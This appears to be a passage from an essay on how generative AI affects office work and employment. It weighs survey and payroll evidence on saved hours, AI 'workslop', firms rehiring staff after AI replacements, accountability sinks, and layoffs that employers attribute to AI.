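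The survey has several weaknesses. Its main question asked about poor work "that you believe is AI-generated" (Collins, *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, 2025). Readers are bad at recognizing AI text, so careless people probably wrote some of these documents. Collins also objects that the survey didn't ask about good AI work or time saved, and didn't estimate what respondents would have received without AI. *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (Axios, 2025) notes that employees were writing poor memos and slides long before AI. BetterUp also offers its own coaching platform as a remedy.

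*Workslop*, a preprint that probably draws on the same project, reports lower figures for 962 desk workers. The 38% who had received workslop lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, which averages about 18 minutes a week across all the workers. In the Microsoft trial, people who used Copilot saved two hours a week on email, so repairs on this scale would cancel only a small part of the gain.

In a later survey, in 2026, JetBrains, which makes software development tools, asked its staff whether they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the 299 who answered had done so, and that it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is about seven hours a month, twice the figure in the preprint. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled such material (73% against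 50%).

Technical staff in this survey who used coding agents also reported saving a median of ten hours in the past week, far more than they lost to colleagues' AI material. But people can badly misjudge their own savings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. JetBrains also sells AI tools, and only 16% of its employees took part.

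Both surveys suggest that senders can overestimate how much time AI saves the firm, because they don't see the time their readers lose. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient. One complained about colleagues who send AI documents with a request to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" *Queue & AI* (2026) models a whole workflow and concludes that estimates based on average savings per task can overstate what an organization gains, since errors that pass review cause rework later.

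Some of the repair work stays with the person who used the tool. In a survey by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports another survey, in which workers saved about eleven hours a week and spent more than six checking and fixing AI output. Workers who fix their own AI output may notice that the tool isn't worth using, while a colleague who repairs someone else's slides can complain but doesn't choose the tool.

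### Firms that brought people back

When AI work disappoints, some firms bring people back. Their explanations are evidence about why they replaced those people in the first place.

Klarna's published figures suggested that AI was better as well as cheaper. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Klarna’s AI Revolution*, the assistant handled two-thirds of customer chats and cut the average time to resolve a problem from eleven minutes to under two, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers still complained, particularly about complicated or sensitive problems. Because most chats are simple, the average could improve even if the hardest cases got worse, which would fit chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski's later admission that too much focus on cost had lowered quality.

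The reversal was only partial, bringing people back to customer service but not necessarily restoring employees' old jobs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still didn't replace employees who left, except by hiring freelance customer service agents. These freelancers work remotely, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

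Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision before the employees had left. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line (both figures are from American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union disputed this and took the case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

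Even if calls fell by 2,000 a week, as the bank reported, that is only about nine per working day for each of the 45 people. At an assumed 30 calls a day each, about 13 people could have handled them. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, but the reported reduction doesn't justify 45 job cuts on its own. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized and let the employees choose whether to stay.

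Ford's case is closer to office work because it involved expert judgment. In June 2026 the company said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford executive who said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Experienced engineers presumably knew things about failures that the requirements left out. Ford still credits AI with part of its recent quality gains.

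IBM is the closest case to an ordinary office role. *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (Information Age, 2026) reports that IBM's human resources AI agent answers 94% of employees' queries, but that the company rehired some workers for tasks that required empathy or subjective judgment. The remaining 6% of queries can be a large share of the work. If each of them takes a person thirty minutes and each of the others takes two, the 6% account for almost half of the time.

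Companies often change course quietly, so it is difficult to say how many have done so. Information Age reports a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which just under a third of US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. The most common reasons included an unexpected need for human oversight, relationship skills and knowledge of the organization. Recruiters benefit from the message that companies are rehiring, and the survey implies that about two-thirds of these managers had not rehired.

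A figure from SHL, which sells tests for job applicants, deserves less weight. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that nearly one in five of the 1,029 US workers SHL surveyed said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That share of all employed Americans would be about 30 million people, so either respondents understood the question loosely or the figure describes a narrower group.

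A firm may notice a bad replacement sooner in customer service than in most other office work. Klarna and the bank could count calls, and dissatisfied customers complained. Colleagues who read a cost deck are more likely to fix a wrong total themselves than to complain about it, so a manufacturer that replaced its analyst with a poor agent might take much longer to find out.

It might also discover other problems. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz (2026) of the Associated Press that firms that replace people often overlook work outside the job description, such as building trust within a team. For the operations analyst, that includes knowing whom to phone at the plant when two freight figures don't match.

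### Accountability sinks

Cost and quality don't explain every decision to use software. Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes the "accountability sink", an arrangement in which no person can be held to account for a decision. For example, an airline employee at the gate tells a passenger that they can't board. The employee is following a policy they can't change, and whoever wrote it never meets the passenger, so the complaint reaches nobody who could act on it.

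An AI agent can produce the same result in an office. Suppose the manufacturer uses one to score its carriers and drops the one with the lowest score. When the carrier asks why, the buyer explains that the system ranked it last, and the head of systems confirms that the agent applied the criteria correctly. The director who approved the criteria has never looked at this carrier's record, so all three can truthfully say that they didn't decide to drop this particular carrier.

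In Elish's moral crumple zone, by contrast, the nearest person takes the blame for the system. A firm can have both problems at once. A carrier may be unable to find anyone responsible, while a manager reprimands a buyer for the loss of a good supplier.

Firms have long used rulebooks, committees and outside consultants as accountability sinks. A language model makes these sinks easier to run because it can write a polite, specific explanation for every refusal at almost no cost. That explanation may not match the calculation that produced the refusal.

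The law limits how much a firm can gain by using AI to avoid blame. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee. A firm can't transfer its liability to software, so avoiding blame is a poor reason to use AI for loan applications or court filings, where the injured party is easy to identify and has a lot to gain from a claim.

Firms can still have a reason to replace people with AI to avoid blame if few of those harmed make a claim. If a thousand customers each lost the C$650 that Jake Moffatt lost, and only ten won it back at a tribunal, the firm would pay C$6,500 for C$650,000 of harm. This can also be true when the injured party has no legal right to a different decision. For example, a carrier usually can't sue because a customer chose another carrier. Rejected job applicants may have a claim, but they seldom learn enough to complain.

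Managers may have a stronger motive than their firms to shift blame to AI. When a decision goes wrong, the firm pays the damages, but the manager who made it may lose a promotion. Saying "the system recommended it" helps the manager even if it is worthless as a legal defense. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that some managers shift responsibility to an AI employee, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted AI for that purpose.

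There is little direct evidence that companies replace people with AI because it is harder to blame. The closest public accusation came from the Finance Sector Union, whose national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called Commonwealth Bank's plan a case of "using AI as a cover" for cutting secure jobs (The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). She was accusing the bank of using AI to justify the cuts, not of handing decisions to software to avoid blame for those decisions. The bank admitted that it had misjudged its staffing needs, which is also consistent with haste.

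### When AI leaves a better record

AI can also make decisions easier to examine. A buyer who dropped a carrier in March may not remember why by June. If the manufacturer keeps the agent's instructions and a list of the files it opened, someone can reconstruct how it reached a carrier's score. They can also change one detail, such as the carrier's location, and run the agent again to see whether the score changes. This test is hard to run on a person who remembers their first answer.

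An agent can also apply the same criteria to the fortieth carrier as to the first, without getting tired or favoring a friend. The firm has to test this, because models can answer the same question differently from run to run. Running the agent five times on each carrier and sending the cases where the runs disagree to a buyer would catch much of this variation, but not an error that the agent makes every time.

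A longer record isn't always more accurate. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead at a software company says people skip meetings because they can read the AI notes, which leaves fewer people who could say that the notes are wrong. The notes may also leave out a delegated task. One person's account doesn't show how common the problem is.

Records help the carrier only if somebody has the time and authority to act on them. A buyer who can read the log, hear the carrier's objection and overrule the score may treat the carrier more fairly than a buyer working from memory. But this review takes paid time, so a firm that adopted the agent to avoid paying a buyer has a reason to skip it.

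## How saved hours do or do not become fewer jobs

A firm that has found work AI can do cheaply, and somebody to answer for it, still has to turn the saved time into a smaller payroll. On paper that is simple. Employees with a Copilot license in the Microsoft email trial saved 1.4 hours a week on average, or 3.5% of a 40-hour week. Twenty-nine of them would save 40.6 hours between them, so 28 people could do the work of 29:

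29 × (1 − 0.035) ≈ 28

Firms can rarely cut that twenty-ninth post straight away, and some end up with more work and the same staff.

### Why saved time is hard to pool

The 1.4 hours come to about 17 minutes a day, scattered between other tasks. To combine the time saved by 29 people and cut one post, the firm has to be able to move work freely among them. A call center can nearly do this, because any agent can take the next call. If every call gets 3.5% shorter, the manager can put 28 agents on a shift instead of 29. Analysts are less interchangeable. One knows the freight contracts and another has dealt with the same plant for years, so if either leaves, the others do that person's work more slowly and make more mistakes.

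Many departments are also too small for the hours saved to add up to a whole job. The manufacturer's four analysts together save 5.6 hours a week, which is 14% of one full-time job. Busy periods make it harder still to cut jobs. If the cost reports are due in the first week of the month and all four analysts work late that week, the firm needs all four, however little they have to do in the third week. Software reduces the number of staff a firm needs only if it saves time when they are busiest.

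Employees usually decide how to use the time AI saves them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers, in which 85% of those who used AI chatbots said they put the time they saved into other tasks in their job. Some of those tasks may be worth more than the ones AI took over, and others may be worth doing only because there is time for them. A manager can't easily tell which, because employees rarely record how they spend 17 minutes.

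These obstacles weaken over time because people leave. If a tenth of the staff resign or retire each year, a department of 29 loses about three people, and the manager can replace two of them and divide the third person's work among the remaining staff. Dismissing someone means paying severance and guessing whose work the others can absorb. Leaving a post empty costs little, and the firm can still fill it later if the others can't absorb the work. Saved hours are therefore likely to reduce hiring before they cause layoffs.

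### The O-ring argument

Even when a firm could combine the saved hours into fewer jobs, it may not want to, because the work AI doesn't do can become more valuable. This idea draws on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of production, one bad step spoils the rest, so the value of the result depends on the quality of every step multiplied together.

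The monthly cost deck works somewhat like this. Suppose its value depends on three steps, each of which the analyst does at 90% of the best possible quality:

figures × slides × presentation = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

If AI makes perfect slides, the deck's value rises to 0.81. Each extra percentage point of quality in the figures then adds 0.9 points to that value, 11% more than the 0.81 points it added before. If the analyst spends the time saved on slides chasing late invoices and raises the quality of the figures to 95%, the deck's value reaches about 0.86.

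The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this reasoning to automation in 2026. A worker who no longer does one task can concentrate on the others, which can raise their pay. Gans and Goldfarb concluded that when a job's tasks depend on each other, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace, because the scores add up tasks as if each stood alone. Their argument partly resembles the "strong bundle" of Garicano and colleagues, in which a firm can't reassign tasks separately. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) also studies how AI changes the tasks that make up a job.

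The same multiplication can also be a reason not to use AI. If the agent's slides reach only 70% quality, the deck's value falls from 0.73 to 0.57, so the firm loses more than a fifth of the value even if the slides are free.

However, the O-ring argument doesn't protect every job. Although careful work on the figures becomes more valuable, the firm may need fewer people to do it. If two analysts both have time to trace the same invoices, the firm needs only one of them. The extra value also shrinks as the remaining work approaches its best possible quality, and it disappears once AI also does the figures and the presentation well enough.

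### How much more work would save the jobs

Demand for work can also rise when its price falls. In the earlier cost example, an agent cut the price of a deck from $150 to $60 and the analyst's time per deck, including checks and remakes, from 150 minutes to 50. The manufacturer would have to order three times as many decks to keep the analyst as busy as before.

If slide decks take less time to make, managers might ask for more of them. A plant manager who gets one deck a month could use one for each product line, or one every two weeks. But the manager has to read each extra deck, and reading time doesn't fall as fast as production time. At some point the manager has enough decks, and any further time saved means fewer hours of paid work.

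The number of people a firm needs in a role is the amount of work it wants done multiplied by the share people still do. The table applies this to a role with 100 employees.

| Share of the role's hours that AI takes | Output the firm must want to keep all 100 jobs | Jobs if it wants twice as much output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.04 times as much | 193 |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 150 |
| 55% | 2.2 times | 90 |
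| 90% | 10 times | 20 |
| 99% | 100 times | 2 |

The 55% row matches the generous count of the analyst's week, in which AI takes 22.1 of the 40 hours. Demand for cost analysis could plausibly double, which would leave 90 of the 100 analysts. Tenfold growth is much harder to imagine. A role can therefore keep most of its jobs while AI does half of the work, then lose them quickly as AI takes on most of the rest.

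### Typists and secretaries

The spread of word processing in American offices fits this pattern. Typists and secretaries used the same machines, but typists did little except type up dictation and handwritten drafts. Secretaries also answered the phone, kept the diary, arranged travel, and decided who could see the boss.

Word processors spread through offices in the 1970s and ended most retyping, because a typist could correct one line without redoing the page. The number of secretaries still grew, from about 3 million in 1972 to 3.9 million in 1983. Personal computers then made it easy for managers to type for themselves.

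The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 900,000 typists in 1983 and has counted fewer than 50,000 in recent years. It still counts a little over three million secretaries and administrative assistants, many of them in medical offices. Total employment has grown by more than half since 1983, and the share of American workers who are secretaries has fallen from nearly 4% to about 2%. These comparisons are rough because the bureau has changed its surveys and job categories since 1983.

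Typists lost their jobs partly because the people they worked for could type for themselves. Something similar could happen to an analyst if a plant manager starts asking an AI agent, instead of the analyst, for figures such as March freight. Those requests would never reach the analyst's department, and nobody would record them as work that AI had taken over.

Some of the secretaries' work passed to other employees. The economist Peter Sassone studied office departments at five large US companies and reported in 1992 that the companies had cut support staff after buying computers, so managers and professionals did more of the support work. He estimated that the companies could have cut staff costs by about 15% by hiring more support staff and letting professionals concentrate on their own jobs.

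If a manager whose time costs $100 an hour spends three hours a week on travel bookings and formatting, the firm pays $300 for work that a secretary at $35 an hour could do for $105. The secretary's salary is easy to find in the budget, while the manager's three hours aren't recorded anywhere. Self-service still saved time on some tasks, such as two-line messages, which take less time to type than to dictate and check.

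The precedent of the word processor may make AI look less threatening to secretaries than it is. A word processor couldn't manage a diary or book a flight, so secretaries kept those tasks when they lost the typing. An AI agent can do both and draft the letter. It can't easily replace a secretary's knowledge of which callers the boss would want to speak to, but few firms will pay a full salary for that alone.

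### How much time AI saves so far

Employed American adults aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, according to surveys that Meng and Chen (2026) cite in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* These workers reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

About 160 million Americans have jobs, so a 2.2% saving in hours would mean around 3.5 million fewer if firms cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. That loss would be hard to see in total employment if it were spread over several years and many industries, because the total normally moves by millions for other reasons. Researchers therefore compare workers or occupations that use AI heavily with others that don't.

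The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has looked for disruption across the whole US economy. Its researchers, summarizing an early report for Brookings, a think tank, found the labor market broadly stable 33 months after the release of ChatGPT, with changes similar in size to those that followed earlier technologies. They acknowledge that their method could miss small disruptions but say it would clearly detect a severe one.

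### The Danish evidence

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is more detailed. It covers 11 occupations chosen because chatbots should affect them early, including office clerks, accountants, customer support staff and human resources professionals. It links workers' survey answers to government records of their pay and hours up to December 2024.

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compares how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use chatbots. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the two groups that existed from the start and any change that affected both, such as a general pay rise. The average effect was close to zero, and the results rule out effects larger than 2%. There was also no measurable effect on heavy users or on people who reported big productivity gains.

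Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire, fire or pay differently from other workplaces, even when they also bought tools and trained staff. This was true in every occupation the researchers studied, including office clerks, so it is some of the most direct evidence on administrative jobs.

The work itself changed more. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the software, such as checking AI output, and the share was around 17% where employers promoted chatbots. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or clerical work, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were already cutting many administrative jobs.

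The study's main weakness is that its records end before firms had agents that could make a whole spreadsheet or slide deck. Even in the workplaces that promoted chatbots most, only 28% of workers used them daily. Danish employers can hire and dismiss fairly easily, so strict labor law probably doesn't explain the lack of job losses.

### What a null result can rule out

When a study finds no clear effect on employment, AI may have eliminated few jobs, or the study may have been unable to detect the losses. Meng and Chen tried to work out which is true of the American research by asking whether the data could rule out the most extreme case, in which every hour workers save becomes an hour of lost employment.

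Workers report saving about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes, for each hour they spend using AI. If firms converted all of that into job cuts, employment would fall by 0.36 hours for each hour of AI use, which Meng and Chen call the full-conversion benchmark. They repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using the government's monthly household survey.

Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by about 1.3% relative to the others. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%. On Meng and Chen's assumptions, the more exposed group spent roughly 13 percentage points more of its hours using AI. Full conversion would then have cut its relative employment by about:

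0.13 × 0.36 ≈ 4.7%

The largest loss consistent with the data is 0.39 hours per hour of AI use, slightly above the benchmark of 0.36. The study therefore can't rule out that every saved hour has already become lost employment, but its best single estimate is a small gain.

Because 0.39 is so close to 0.36, small choices in the calculation can change the conclusion. One version, which removed an earlier trend in employment, at first ruled out full conversion, but no longer did when Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. They also disclose that they made several choices after seeing the results.

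The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it seems to rise much more slowly, though that pattern is too uncertain to be conclusive. If the pattern also holds within the groups, the difference in AI use is smaller than 13 points, and the employment data rule out even less.

The Danish study gives a tighter limit because it recorded which workplaces had promoted AI. Meng and Chen calculate that its results are consistent with job losses of at most about a third of the time saved, if all the losses fell on young workers. They warn against comparing this figure directly with the American ones, which define the loss differently. Still, a survey of which firms use AI can reveal more than a larger one that infers AI use from job titles.

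### Young workers in exposed occupations

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026, and finds no economy-wide job losses from AI. But the data do contain the clearest sign of change so far, which is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of others their age.

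From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in highly exposed occupations fell by about 11%. In less exposed occupations, it rose by about 10%. Together these changes produce the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap is growth that the exposed group missed, so 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier on the same measure, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

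*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave an older figure of 16%, which is still cited. The 16% and 19% figures don't form a trend, because the 16% comes from a different calculation, which allows for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. In the August 2026 revision, estimates of that kind still point the same way but depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

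The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, as one would expect if they absorb saved hours by leaving posts empty. The falls are largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Young workers have also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice. For example, a new analyst or an AI agent can lay out a comparison with budget on the first day, but it takes experience to know that the plant always books its freight late.

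Other causes could explain part of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and hiring freezes affect young people most because they apply for more of the new jobs. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, which Meng and Chen summarize, found a 12.4% relative fall in employment for exposed workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they measured kept widening well after rates had peaked.

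Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it. Part of the gap also opened before many people used generative AI. Meng and Chen report similar relative falls for young workers in these occupations around the recessions of 2001 and 2008 to 2009, when AI can't have been the cause. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, so the firms ADP covers may not be typical.

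Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danish workers, but firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots were not responsible for it. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, at least up to the end of 2024. It could miss firms that stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do that work later, since those firms might not yet have given their staff chatbots.

Unemployment figures show less change than the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the 19% gap in the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get an analyst's job and works in a restaurant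 instead still counts as employed.

Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, combined workforce records with spending data from Ramp, a company that sells expense software, for more than 21,000 US firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their staff by about 10% over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by 12%. But firms that adopted AI were already growing faster and were more likely to have venture capital funding. Growing firms buy more of most things, including software, so these increases don't show that AI created the jobs.

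AI is probably one cause of the weaker hiring of young people, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of its share. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and Britain. According to a review published by Brookings, it is premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers.

### Changes in what firms advertise

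Firms can also use saved time by changing what a job involves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge how much AI could speed up each task. By this measure, the average AI exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell during 2023, and then partly recovered.

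From late 2023, 52% of the decline came from shifts in hiring toward less exposed jobs, and 39.5% came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. A combination of the two accounted for the rest. For example, a firm might stop advertising for a report writer, or it might still advertise for an analyst but ask for less report writing and more work with suppliers.

Job advertisements are an imperfect record of work, because employers copy old ones and list tasks that nobody does. The study also used a language model to judge exposure. It still helps explain how AI can have a large effect on tasks but a small effect on employment, since the second analyst in the example keeps a job.

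### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, tracks the job cuts US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to its own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year, compared with 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025, and to 214,218 since 2023.

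AI accounted for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, according to CME Group (2026), but only 1,265 in October. May and November together make up 42% of the year's total so far, so a few large announcements probably drive the count. A rise from one month to the next is very weak evidence of what AI can do.

Announced job cuts that cite AI are also small beside ordinary turnover. They have averaged about 13,000 a month this year, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The AI-linked total since 2023 equals only 6% to 10% of the jobs that would have gone if firms had cut staff in proportion to the time workers report saving.

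Total announced job cuts fell by 41% in the first eleven months of 2026, but this doesn't show that AI is harmless, because more than half of the fall came from the government sector, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025.

The reasons employers give for job cuts can be misleading. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, told CBS News (2026) that the money for the roles is going to AI even if AI isn't replacing the individual jobs. The manufacturer could dismiss an analyst to help pay for a new data system, and the cut would count as AI-related even if the remaining analysts did all the work.

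Announced job cuts can also include posts that were already empty, and some of the cuts never take place, as CME Group (2026) points out. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies that cited AI in November, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That plan could change before then, and much of that workforce probably works in factories and warehouses rather than offices.

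In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said the data don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale. That is a reasonable description of the whole labor market, but it is weaker evidence about one department or one age group, where the changes so far are largest.

The count can also miss jobs that AI removed. If an analyst resigns in March and the manufacturer spreads the work among three colleagues and an AI agent, it has no layoff to announce. Klarna's practice of not replacing people who leave has the same effect. To measure these losses, researchers have to look for vacancies that firms would once have advertised but no longer do.
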